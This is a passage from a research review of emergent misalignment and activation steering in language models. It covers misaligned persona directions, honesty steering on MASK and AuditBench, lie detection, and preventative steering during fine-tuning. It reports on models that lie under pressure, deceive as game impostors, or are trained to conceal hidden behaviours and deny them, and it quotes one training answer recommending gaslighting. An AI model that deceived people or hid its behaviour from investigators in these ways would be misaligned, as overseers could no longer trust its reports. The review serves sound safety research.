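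Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, reach a similar conclusion about other Qwen2.5 models. They distinguish erosion, in which fine-tuning moves a model back toward its state before alignment training, from amplification, in which fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona. The two axes were nearly at right angles. Erosion was large, but only amplification was specific to emergent misalignment. A model can evidently lose some of its alignment training without strengthening a misaligned persona, which fits OpenAI's distinction between protective features and drivers.

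Drake and Eberstadt also trained a model that moved to the opposite side of the misaligned direction on its own. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank adapters, it moved toward the misaligned persona (cosine 0.17 for the smallest adapter), and models trained this way gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. When they updated every weight on the same data, the cosine was −0.10 and the rate was 0.3%. They describe the second model's bad behaviour as confined to the kind of task in the training data. That task was giving users vulnerable code without a warning, so the shift away from the persona was hardly a shift toward honesty. Both cosines are small, so most of each model's change lay along other directions.

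### The geometry of personality

The misaligned direction might also be one part of a larger map of character traits. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues built such a map from standard personality profiles. These included the Big Five (such as agreeableness and neuroticism), the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) and traits specific to language models, such as sycophancy. The arrangement of the traits changed little when fine-tuning misaligned a model. Directions taken from the original model also worked on its misaligned copies.

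This seems to conflict with Costa and Vicente's proposal that bad fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. Both could be right, since a model might retain its trait directions but use them less distinctly when it plays a role. A stable map also doesn't guarantee a stable honesty direction, since fine-tuning rotated the truth direction in misaligned Llama.

The most important directions in the map concerned social valence, roughly whether a trait is good or bad for other people. They included the "evil" persona vector and a general valence vector. Aneja and colleagues found that ablating these directions raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying them kept it below 3%.

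This seems to contradict the experiments in which ablating a misaligned direction made models better. One possible explanation comes from the worked example, where the aligned answers had a negative component along *v*, so ablation moved them toward the misaligned mean. If ordinary answers are also on the good side of the valence directions, ablation moves them closer to evil, and multiplying the component by a factor above one moves them further away. Whatever the reason, a valence direction is an uncertain guide to honesty, because a comforting lie may well be on its good side and an unwelcome truth on its bad side.

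Steering a model toward good traits may also change it less than steering it toward bad ones. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and gained at most 10 points with the strongest steering. Trustworthiness, epistemic humility and ethical behaviour were natural in both models. The largest gains came from steering toward exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

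A direction toward trustworthiness may therefore change little in a healthy model, while directions toward several kinds of falsehood change a lot. But Zeng and colleagues scored trustworthiness on questions like those a patient might ask a clinician, which put little pressure on a model to lie. A model could score well on them and still lie on MASK, where an honesty direction could improve its answers more.

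### The angle between honesty and misalignment

The most direct evidence would be the cosine between an honesty direction and a misaligned direction from the same model, but no one appears to have published that measurement. The closest measurements are in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026). They used contrasting system prompts to extract directions for honesty and six other traits from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then measured how far fine-tuning moved the models along all seven.

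One pattern accounted for 78.6% of the variation in these movements. In that pattern, models became less harmless (weight 0.602), less helpful (0.521) and less honest (0.303), and more power-seeking (0.305). The weight for honesty was about half the weight for harmlessness.

These weights are not cosines with a misaligned direction. Harmless fine-tuning produces much the same pattern. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the model in almost exactly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. The trait directions also overlap. In Llama, the directions for the four desirable traits (honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility) had an average pairwise cosine of 0.37. If honesty and harmlessness had that cosine, a one-unit loss along harmlessness alone would lower the honesty reading by 0.37, so the weight of 0.303 could come largely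 from lost harmlessness.

Even so, the honesty reading was informative. Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor to predict misalignment from the seven readings, and it missed 1.8% of the checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned. A monitor that used only the honesty reading missed 2.8%. Movement along an honesty direction therefore tracks emergent misalignment closely in these models, but because the traits overlap, other readings might have done nearly as well.

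In their comparison of the trait directions, power-seeking, sycophancy and overconfidence all pointed away from the desirable traits, with average cosines from −0.20 in Qwen to −0.45 in Gemma. The most strongly opposed pair in any of the four models had a cosine of −0.66, so honesty was not the exact reverse of any of the three, even sycophancy, which looks like its natural opposite. If a misaligned direction behaves like these traits, reversing it would increase honesty somewhat but mostly change other things.

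Measuring the missing cosine will require a careful baseline. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the directions for sycophancy and lying in six models and reports cosines from 0.44 to 0.73. Its baseline, made from 500 random permutations, is stricter than one made from random directions, and its 95th percentile was between 0.30 and 0.50. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured cosine of 0.44 was only slightly above the baseline of 0.38. A cosine of −0.4 between honesty and misalignment might likewise mean little. The six cosines also suggest that honesty may not have a single direction, since the directions for even two closely related kinds of dishonesty align only partly.

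### Is the assistant persona honest or only helpful?

Of the candidates so far, the assistant persona has the best record of repairing misaligned models. Some evidence suggests it is also honest. In Qwen, "transparent" was among the traits closest to the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis, while "enigmatic" and "subversive" were at the other end. In one of their conversations, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious, and Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality. With capping, it responded to the same messages with appropriate doubt. This is a single example selected by the researchers, but in it, returning the model to the assistant persona made it less willing to flatter a false belief.

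Other evidence points to helpfulness more than honesty. When Lu and colleagues steered base models toward the assistant, the models described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful, and mentioned jobs such as therapist and consultant. The traits most similar to Llama's default assistant were strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive. A diplomatic and supportive person may well be honest, but those qualities don't make them so. OpenAI's ten latents similarly suggest a character who gives clear, considerate advice.

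The strongest evidence is that GPT-4o often lies on MASK with its assistant persona intact. When a user asks for a press release with a false poverty rate, a model can be helpful by writing the lie. Restoring the assistant persona in a misaligned model would probably not stop it from telling such lies.

MASK's prompts may themselves weaken the assistant persona, though. Many of them give the model a job and an employer with an interest in the answer, and Lu and colleagues found that assigning a role can move a model away from its default character. If that is why models lie on MASK, turning up the assistant persona could make even a model that isn't misaligned more honest. Neither OpenAI nor Lu and colleagues report testing this. One test would be to run MASK on GPT-4o and on a misaligned copy, each with and without the assistant persona latent turned up.

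## How honest does steering toward honesty make a model?

Restoring the assistant persona may not stop a model from lying under pressure. Steering along a direction for honesty itself is a more direct approach. It dates to 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published representation engineering and Kenneth Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention. Ren and colleagues found that representation engineering could make models more honest on the MASK benchmark. Later tests cover a wider range of lies, including those told by an emergently misaligned model.

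### A direction for admitting mistakes

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) builds its honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a model has to report its own failure. In one, the system prompt tells the model that it missed a security flaw when reviewing code in an earlier session, and the affected user then asks about the review. Each scenario has two system prompts that differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. An answer that leaves out the failure counts as dishonest, so the contrast covers misleading omissions, which MASK does not detect.

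Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered every scenario under both prompts. The researchers averaged the activations over each answer to get a vector *e*, then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell the honest answers from the dishonest ones:

P(honest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w · e* + *b*)))

Training sets the vector *w* and the number *b*. Dividing *w* by its length gives the honesty direction *u*. The classifier is undecided when *w · e* + *b* = 0, which happens when the component along *u* equals

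*m* = −*b* / ‖*w*‖

Logistic regression gives a direction, *u*, and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. On Llama, *u* had an average cosine of 0.94 with the difference in means from the same answers, so the two methods gave similar directions. On Qwen3.6-27B, which the team used to repeat many of the tests, the average was 0.80.

### Fixed, target and mirror steering

Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of using the direction. Fixed steering is the usual kind, which adds the same vector to every token:

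*h′* = *h* + αΔ*u*

Here Δ is the gap between the honest and dishonest averages along *u*. The other two methods first compute the token's own component, ρ = *h · u*, and change the activation only if ρ is below the boundary *m*. Target steering moves every such token to the same place:

*h′* = *h* + (*s* − ρ)*u*, with *s* = μ + ασ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers' components. Mirror steering reflects the token across the boundary:

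*h′* = *h* + 2α(*m* − ρ)*u*

Suppose the boundary is at 0, honest answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and dishonest answers average −2. With α = 1, the methods move three tokens as follows.

| Component before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Fixed steering moves the token that was already on the honest side as far as the others, while target and mirror steering don't move it. Target and mirror steering differ most for the token just below the boundary, which target steering moves a long way and mirror steering barely moves.

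The strengths that worked best on Llama were much greater than 1. Fixed steering used α = 4, or four times the gap between the two averages. Mirror steering also used 4, which moves a token from below the boundary to seven times as far above it. Target steering used 36, which set its target 36 standard deviations above the honest mean, much further than any of the 50 honest answers. These methods therefore push activations into a region that the original examples do not cover, and only behavioural tests can show what the model does there.

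### Results when a prompt asks for lies

The team tested the direction on 112 new self-report scenarios, with a judge model scoring honesty from 0 to 100. Llama scored 93 when prompted to be truthful and 24 when prompted to deflect. Target steering raised the score under the deflection prompt to 77, fixed steering to 75 and mirror steering to 62. These scores may be somewhat too high because the team chose the layer and strengths using the same scenarios. They kept those settings for later tests, so the later results are more convincing.

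On MASK, target steering raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and mirror steering raised it to 75.5%. Llama's share of lies fell from 46.4% to 18.8% with target steering and 24.5% with mirror steering, reductions of about 60% and 47%. The gains were largest for well-known facts and facts given in the prompt, and smaller for made-up statistics. Qwen's honesty score rose from 63.2% to 78.4% with target steering and 76.0% with mirror steering.

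Part of the improvement on Llama may come from damage to the model. Target steering lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 82.2% to 65.8%. Models also gain points on MASK for evasion and unsettled beliefs, so a confused model can score higher without becoming more honest. The mirror result is firmer evidence because MMLU accuracy fell by only about three points. On Qwen, target steering lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so the gain there does not depend on a large loss of knowledge.

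Herbster and colleagues traced the damage to the effect of target steering on ordinary text. When Llama answers exam questions, many of its activations fall near or below the honesty boundary, and target steering moves those below it to the distant target. The classifier learned to separate confessions from deflections, but most text is neither, so a position below the boundary doesn't always indicate dishonesty, as with a correct exam answer.

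Another doubt is that *u* might partly represent having been told to deflect, because the honest and dishonest prompts used to build it differ only in their final instruction. One result supports this doubt. Target steering scored 42 instead of 77 when the researchers steered only the tokens of the answer and not the prompt. Most of the improvement therefore depends on changing how the model processes the prompt, and Herbster and colleagues suggest that this weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. A direction that only cancelled instructions to lie would help against a malicious prompt but would have little effect on a model that lies for other reasons.

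### Results when nobody asks for lies

Two further tests involve lies with other causes. In the game *Among Us*, a few impostors try to win without the other players, the crewmates, finding out who they are. In a text version played by language models, impostors lie to the crewmates because lying helps them win. Herbster and colleagues steered both impostors, but not the crewmates, toward honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering.

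The researchers argue that neither method measurably harms capability, so the impostors must have lost because they were more honest. But in their own tests, target steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so it may also have made the model a worse player. Mirror steering does much less damage, so its 80% figure is the better estimate of how honesty affects an impostor's chances. With either method, the game measures who wins, not how often the impostors lie.

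In AuditBench, the dishonesty comes from training. Its developers fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked, then gave an AI investigator tools for finding it. With the new honesty direction as one of those tools, the investigator identified the behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with AuditBench's original honesty-steering tool.

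The AuditBench result is the best evidence that the direction does more than cancel an instruction in the prompt. It is also hard to explain as general damage to the model, since a confused model would be unlikely to help an investigator name the right behaviour. But the models had to reveal one particular secret to a persistent questioner, which is a narrower task than being honest in ordinary use.

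### An honest model that is still misaligned

In the most relevant test for an honest counterpart, Herbster and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B emergently misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice, then steered it with the original model's honesty direction. The alignment score in the table is a judge's average rating on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | MASK honesty score | Misalignment rate | Average alignment score |
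|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned on risky advice | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuned, target steering | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, mirror steering | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered the honesty score by about 10 points, and steering raised it by 28 to 33. The steered model therefore lied much less than the original model. Most of the lies that steering removed can't have come from the financial data, because the original model already lied on 43.7% of the examples.

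Steering improved alignment much less than honesty. Target steering removed about 40% of the misaligned answers, and mirror steering removed about half. The average alignment score recovered less than a third of what it had lost. The steered model resembled the truthful villain in the earlier worked example. It was more honest than the original model but gave misaligned answers to between a fifth and a quarter of the questions, whereas the original gave none.

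If the honesty direction were the exact opposite of the misaligned one, steering that raised honesty well above its original level should also have removed most of the misalignment. It did not, which fits better with two directions that overlap only partly. The result is also consistent with the finding that GPT-4o's toxic persona is mainly about open malice.

It is less clear why misalignment fell. Some misaligned answers are dishonest, such as when the model hides a risk it knows about, and honesty steering could correct those. Alternatively, the honesty direction may contain something besides honesty, such as care for the user, since admitting a mistake to the person it affected involves both. Strong steering in any direction might also disrupt misaligned answers. Mirror steering produced the lower misalignment rate, but target steering produced the higher honesty score, which weakly suggests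 that the two improvements do not have a single cause. Steering with a random vector at the same strength would show how much of the fall comes from disruption alone.

The experiment covers one model and one dataset. Financial advice may be an easy case, because models trained on it usually admit to being misaligned. A harder test would be whether honesty steering gets the inverted personas found by Weckauff and colleagues to describe themselves accurately.

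The missing counterpart to this experiment would be to steer the financial model against its misaligned direction until it gave almost no misaligned answers, and then run MASK. If the honesty score stayed near 46%, or rose only to the original 56%, the separation would hold both ways.

### Did fine-tuning rotate the honesty direction?

The honesty direction came from the original model and still worked after fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment "does not rotate the honesty direction". They infer this from the transfer alone and do not report the cosine similarity between the two models' honesty directions.

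Successful transfer is weak evidence about rotation. Suppose fine-tuning turns the honesty direction from *u* to *u′*, with an angle θ between them. Adding an amount *a* along the old direction changes the component along the new one by

*a*(*u · u′*) = *a* cos θ

Steering at 60 degrees from the honesty direction still pushes along that direction with half the strength. The strengths in these experiments were so large that half might be enough. In the same Llama model, Sturgeon and colleagues' original truth probe still worked after the truth direction had rotated to a cosine of about 0.58 with its original direction.

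The steered honesty scores are evidence against steering being much less effective in the misaligned model. Target steering reached 79.4% in the misaligned model and 81.2% in the original, and mirror steering reached 74.6% and 75.5%. However, the scores could be nearly equal because steering had already raised honesty in both models as far as this direction can.

Testing weaker steering would help settle the question. If the direction had rotated to a cosine of 0.58 and nothing else had changed, the misaligned model would need about 1.7 times as large a push as the original model for the same gain. A simpler test would be to run the 50 scenarios on the fine-tuned model, extract a new direction and compute its cosine with the original. For now, the evidence supports the researchers' more cautious statement elsewhere that fine-tuning "largely preserved" the direction. That would be enough for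 a developer who wants to extract a direction from a trusted model and apply it to later versions.

### Why earlier studies found weaker effects

These results are much stronger than earlier ones. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and simple prompting did better than steering. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty methods in five settings in which Claude models lie, including MASK and a model trained to deny following a secret instruction. Honesty steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. The best fine-tuning method raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, or to 65% with a suitable prompt.

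Herbster and colleagues reply that the earlier vectors came from less suitable examples and that researchers need to search for the right layer. Their search supports the second point. Steering worked best at layer 26 of 80 in Llama and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen, and was much less effective in very early and very late layers. The AuditBench comparison also favours their approach, because both steering tools were tested on the same target models. But they changed the examples and the steering method together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

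Herbster and colleagues also contrast their 60% reduction in lies on MASK with a reduction of about 15% in the work on Claude. The 60% comes from target steering, which badly damaged Llama's exam performance; mirror steering reduced lies by 47%. The two studies also used different models. On MASK, Herbster and colleagues compare steering only with an unsteered model. This answers the claim that honesty steering hardly works, but doesn't test whether an honesty prompt would work better.

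### Learning to steer from pairs of personas

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) compares steering with prompting. Clark trained on 800 pairs of prompts that are identical except that one calls the model honest and the other dishonest. The prompts stop before the model answers, so nobody has to label answers as good or bad. At the last token, about 95% of the activation is the same in both prompts, and the difference, *d*, marks the axis from dishonest to honest.

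Subtracting one set of activations from the other and adding the result as a vector had no effect on the small model Clark tested most. He therefore trained an adapter, which rotates and rescales the main patterns in the model's weight matrices according to a strength of +1 or −1. The key term in the training objective is

cos(δ₊, *d*) × cos(δ₋, *d*)

where δ₊ and δ₋ are the changes that the two strengths make to the difference between the paired prompts. The product is negative when the changes point in opposite directions along *d*, and training pushes it down. Other terms keep the text coherent and the model's answers in a consistent order. The objective is symmetrical, so Clark needs a small validation set to find out which strength means honest.

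He then tested the adapter on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty often conflicts with another value, such as loyalty or self-interest. His main score, from 0 to 100, rewards answers that change in the intended direction. It penalises changes in the wrong direction and changes on 40 control questions about topics such as arithmetic or a favourite colour. These are the results for Gemma-3-1B.

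| Method | Steering score | Honesty answers changed | Changed the wrong way | Control answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Prompt written by a language model | 13.0 | – | – | – |
| Simple prompt | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Adding a fixed vector | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AntiPaSTO changed more answers than prompting did, and on the honesty questions it usually changed them in the right direction. But it also changed almost half of the control answers, which should have stayed the same. Compared with the simple prompt, it changed three times as many honesty answers and three and a half times as many control answers, so on these raw figures it was no more selective.

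An experiment on OLMo-3-7B-Think raises the same concern. Prompting the model to be honest had the same effect on its answers as prompting it to be dishonest, which suggests that it resisted the instruction. AntiPaSTO did better than prompting, moving answers to honesty questions by 0.8 units of log-odds between the two strengths. But it moved answers to arithmetic questions by 1.0 and answers to questions about arbitrary preferences by 1.6.

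The method is also unreliable across models. Results vary with the random seed, and in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma the score fell to 5.5 with the default settings. Clark reached 43.9 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma after trying other settings, but got no higher than 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The dilemmas also measure a different kind of honesty from MASK. They test which action a model favours when honesty has a downside, and a model can recommend that someone tell a colleague the truth while misreporting its own beliefs. AntiPaSTO is evidence that steering toward honesty can carry over from simple personas to complicated choices, but it doesn't establish that the steered model lies less.

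### Detecting a lie and preventing one

Adding the raw difference between Clark's paired prompts did nothing, even though the prompts differ in honesty. A direction can separate two sets of examples well without giving any control over behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested this on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including deception and manipulation, and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how well a vector separated its examples and how strongly it steered the model. Every vector came from one layer, so searching over layers might have changed the result for some behaviours.

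Detection can also succeed in realistic tasks where steering fails. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) could predict an AI agent's false report from its activations, but steering toward honesty reduced false reports only in the kind of situation they had used to build the direction.

A lie detector can use anything that tends to accompany a lie. If models usually lie when a prompt mentions an employer's interests, a direction for "employer's interests" will help predict lies. Steering against that direction won't necessarily make the model honest, because the model may have other reasons to lie, or other parts of its activations may still represent what its employer wants.

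Researchers also can't count on a lie detector to work on every kind of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recognise lies that open models had told. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better. The study tested fine-tuned classifiers rather than single directions, but it gives another reason to check an honesty direction on lies unlike those used to find it.

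It can be hard to establish that a test model is lying, because fine-tuning may have changed its beliefs or taught it to repeat a claim without holding any belief about it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of existing models trained to lie and found that most showed only limited evidence of a belief that contradicted their statements. They argue that this makes earlier results on lie detection difficult to interpret.

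This problem is less serious for AuditBench. Herbster and colleagues' direction contained no information about the hidden behaviours, so if steering made a model reveal one, the model must already have represented it in some form. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues reason similarly about their own methods. An intervention that contains no information about the right answers can't supply them to the model, so an increase in truthful answers suggests that the model had been withholding them.

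### Side effects on other traits

An honesty direction may also change behaviour that has nothing to do with honesty. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such effects in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five steering methods to reduce refusals, hallucination or bias, and then tested the steered models on the other behaviours in their benchmark. They calculate the overall side effect as

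entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the average covers every dataset outside the behaviour they were trying to change. Squaring the differences stops improvements and losses from cancelling out.

All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours such as sycophancy worsened the most, by up to 76%. Steering a model to stop refusing harmful requests often made its moral judgements worse, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views unpredictably, by 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Siu and colleagues did not steer toward honesty, and hallucination is only a rough substitute because it concerns accuracy and support from the context more than sincerity. Still, nothing suggests that steering toward honesty would avoid such side effects.

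Honesty steering also reduced misalignment in the financial model, which is a welcome side effect, but other side effects might be harmful. An honest answer in the 50 self-report scenarios discloses everything about the failure, so steering along the direction derived from them could make a model disclose too much in general. It might reveal a user's private information or the confidential part of a system prompt, even though it could keep these secret without lying. MASK would not penalise this, so researchers would need to test for it separately, with prompts where the right answer is to decline openly.

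## What does steering during training do?

Honesty steering works only while the vector is applied, and applying it can weaken some of the model's abilities. An alternative is to steer only during fine-tuning and remove the vector before anyone uses the model. This tends to have the opposite effect to steering during use. Adding a bad trait's vector during fine-tuning can leave a model with less of the trait, and steering away from a misaligned persona can leave the model more misaligned.

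### Why the effect can reverse

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until its answers match the training examples. Suppose that matching a set of bad examples requires a component of 4 along the direction *v* for some bad trait, and that the model starts at 0. If researchers add *s* units of *v* throughout training, the weights only have to supply the rest:

learned component = 4 − *s*

| Steering during training | Component during training | Component after steering stops |
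|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| +3 | 4 | 1 |
| −3 | 4 | 7 |
| +6 | 4 | −2 |

The model fits its data equally well in every row. With +3 the weights learn only 1, and with −3 they have to learn 7 to overcome the steering. When the steering stops, only the learned part remains. Lambert explains the +3 case the same way, saying that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift along that direction itself.

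This simplified model treats a trait as a single number, assumes training makes up the difference exactly, and ignores every other way the language model could fit the data. Steering a language model after training doesn't cause the same reversal, because its weights no longer change in response.

### Adding the bad trait's vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors and the +3 approach, which they called preventative steering. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared this approach with subtracting the vector after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 question-and-answer versions of each fact. Learning to state new facts can also make a model more likely to make things up, because true statements it has never seen are hard for it to distinguish from invented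 ones.

Preventative steering and subtracting the vector after training could each bring the model's hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100. Fine-tuning without steering raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With preventative steering, accuracy reached 79%, compared with only 37% with subtraction. Subtraction also substantially lowered the model's MMLU score, which preventative steering preserved. The comparison is fair because both methods reached the same hallucination score, but it covers only one model. Preventative steering may do less damage because the finished model runs without intervention, whereas subtraction alters every answer, including those where the model correctly recalls a fact.

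By the same arithmetic, steering during training on harmless data should push a trait below its starting level. If a model has a sycophancy component of 1 and the examples give it no reason to change, adding 3 during training should leave it at −2. Chen and Arditi found such a drop when they trained a model on correct medical answers. Its sycophancy and hallucination stayed at their modest original levels without steering, but fell to about zero with preventative steering.

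Tang, Murillo and colleagues found preventative steering less effective in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy was still 28% to 76% and hallucination 70% to 95%. They steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain part of the difference. Subtracting the vectors gave trait scores below 6%, but Tang and colleagues did this on the original models, which scored only 4% to 34% without steering. Their experiment therefore doesn't show which method works better on a model that has already learned the trait.

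Steering during training barely changed MMLU scores, but it did change how the models responded to dangerous requests. After training on hallucinated answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen complied with 72.3% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and with only 4.4% when the team added the hallucination vector during training. Much of this improvement may come from undoing damage done by the training data, since models trained on sycophantic answers complied far less often even without steering. Adding the sycophancy vector raised Llama's compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%, but these are single runs, so the small increase is uncertain. Still, a vector named after one trait can clearly affect others, and training may compensate for those effects too.

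### How well does the arithmetic hold?

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) examines how preventative steering works, mostly using the evil vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one training example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting the person and isolating them. Training on this data gave the model an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Adding twice the evil vector at one layer during training reduced the score to 33.3. On milder data, steering lowered it from 34.3 to 1.3.

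Steering during training doesn't reduce the evil score much unless it uses the right direction. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the score in place, and the sycophancy vector left 95%. This makes sense because a model that learns to counteract a random vector learns a shift that has little to do with evil.

If the weights settle at 4 − *s*, their starting point shouldn't matter either. Grant and colleagues tested this by further training a model they had already made evil on the same data, with and without preventative steering. Its score ended 61.0 points lower with steering than without. The difference was 58.4 points when they started from the original model. Preventative steering can therefore remove a trait as well as prevent one, even while the model is still being trained on data that produces it.

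The arithmetic fares less well inside the model. At each step, training follows the gradient, which gives the direction of change that would reduce the training error *L* fastest. Grant and colleagues measured how this direction lines up with the evil vector:

cos(−∂*L*/∂*h*, *v*)

A positive value means that training is pushing the activation toward evil, and a negative value means that it is pushing the activation away. The average was positive without steering and negative with it, so the steering had overshot, as in the +6 row of the table, where the model ends up below its starting point. But the real model's evil score rose from close to zero to 33.3, so it must have learned some of the evil behaviour in ways that a single component doesn't capture.

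In further tests, Grant and colleagues forced the gradient along *v* to be positive or negative. As expected, the model learned more of the trait when the gradient was positive and less when it was negative. But removing that part of the gradient only weakened the protection from preventative steering, so other effects must contribute. The size of the change in the gradient also did not predict how well preventative steering worked across different traits and models.

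Preventative steering can also block harmless learning. The team wrote all the evil answers in capital letters and checked whether a steered model would still learn to write in capitals. Without steering, the model's answers were 99.4% uppercase. Steering at the strength that cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5 also cut the uppercase share to 50.8%. Stronger steering almost eliminated the evil behaviour but also blocked the capitals. An MMLU score wouldn't reveal this problem, because it measures what the model already knew rather than what it failed to learn from the new data.

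### Steering away from the misaligned persona

Drake and Eberstadt tested the opposite sign. They first checked that their misaligned directions had a causal effect, by transplanting one from a misaligned Qwen2.5-32B model into another version of the model that shared only its pre-training. The effect was small but well above the controls. In one case, they took the direction from a base model trained on insecure code and added it to a model trained on secure code. Of 2,000 answers, 67 were misaligned, compared with 1 when they added a random vector and 3 when they added nothing. Over three more training runs, transplants produced an average misalignment rate of 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random vectors. These rates include incoherent answers in the total, so they are slightly lower than the usual measure would give.

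Ablating a direction in a finished model had a larger effect. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own misaligned direction lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. Ablating the direction from insecure-code training didn't remove the misbehaviour, which is further evidence that the two kinds of data don't share one simple direction.

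They then steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its misaligned direction while fine-tuning all its weights on the same medical advice. After they removed the steering, the misalignment rate averaged 49.7%, compared with 24.2% for models they had never steered. Steering roughly doubled the rate in each of three training runs. Steering along random directions instead gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

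In the first run, the rate rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% with weaker steering and 51.2% with stronger steering. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, because steering of −3 leaves 7 and steering of −6 leaves 10. It doesn't explain why random steering lowered the rate. One possible reason is that steering of any kind interferes with learning.

This is the mirror image of preventative steering, as Drake and Eberstadt point out. They don't report steering toward the persona on the medical data, so the evidence for the two signs of steering comes from different experiments. They did steer toward it while training on insecure code, and the resulting model was no more misaligned than one steered along a random direction. Steering a model toward a villain during training doesn't have to teach it to be one, because the steering already supplies what the weights would otherwise learn.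 The insecure code experiment is a weak test, however, because that data hardly misaligned models of this size in the first place.

### What determines the size of the pull?

The 4 in the arithmetic stands for how far the data move the model along *v*, which also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt found that when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the smallest adapters caused the most misalignment. The misalignment rate was 10.4% with a rank-one adapter, 1.3% with a rank-64 adapter (which can write along 64 directions), and almost zero when they updated every weight. They think a small adapter has too little room to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so it uses the persona as a shortcut, while a larger update can learn the skill directly.

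They tested this by measuring how quickly the training error falls as activations move toward the persona. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, −0.37 on secure code and about zero along a random direction. After they fine-tuned every weight on insecure code, the slope was only −0.004, so moving toward the persona no longer helped the model fit the data.

The size of the slope after full fine-tuning also tracked how misaligned the models became on four datasets.

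| Training data | Size of slope after training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and Drake and Eberstadt describe this result as tentative. If it holds up, a developer could use the slope to estimate how strongly a dataset is likely to draw on the persona.

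### Ablating the direction during training

Ablation during training has a different effect from steering in either direction. It always sets the component along *v* to zero, so changing *h · v* before the ablation doesn't affect the training error. Training therefore gets no signal to increase or decrease *h · v*. Steering passes that signal through, so the weights can compensate.

Drake and Eberstadt ablated the misaligned direction while training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code, then removed the ablation before testing. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% when they ablated a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% with random ablation, so it kept most of the narrow behaviour. This was a single run, but Casademunt and colleagues got a roughly tenfold reduction in misalignment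 with a similar method in 2025.

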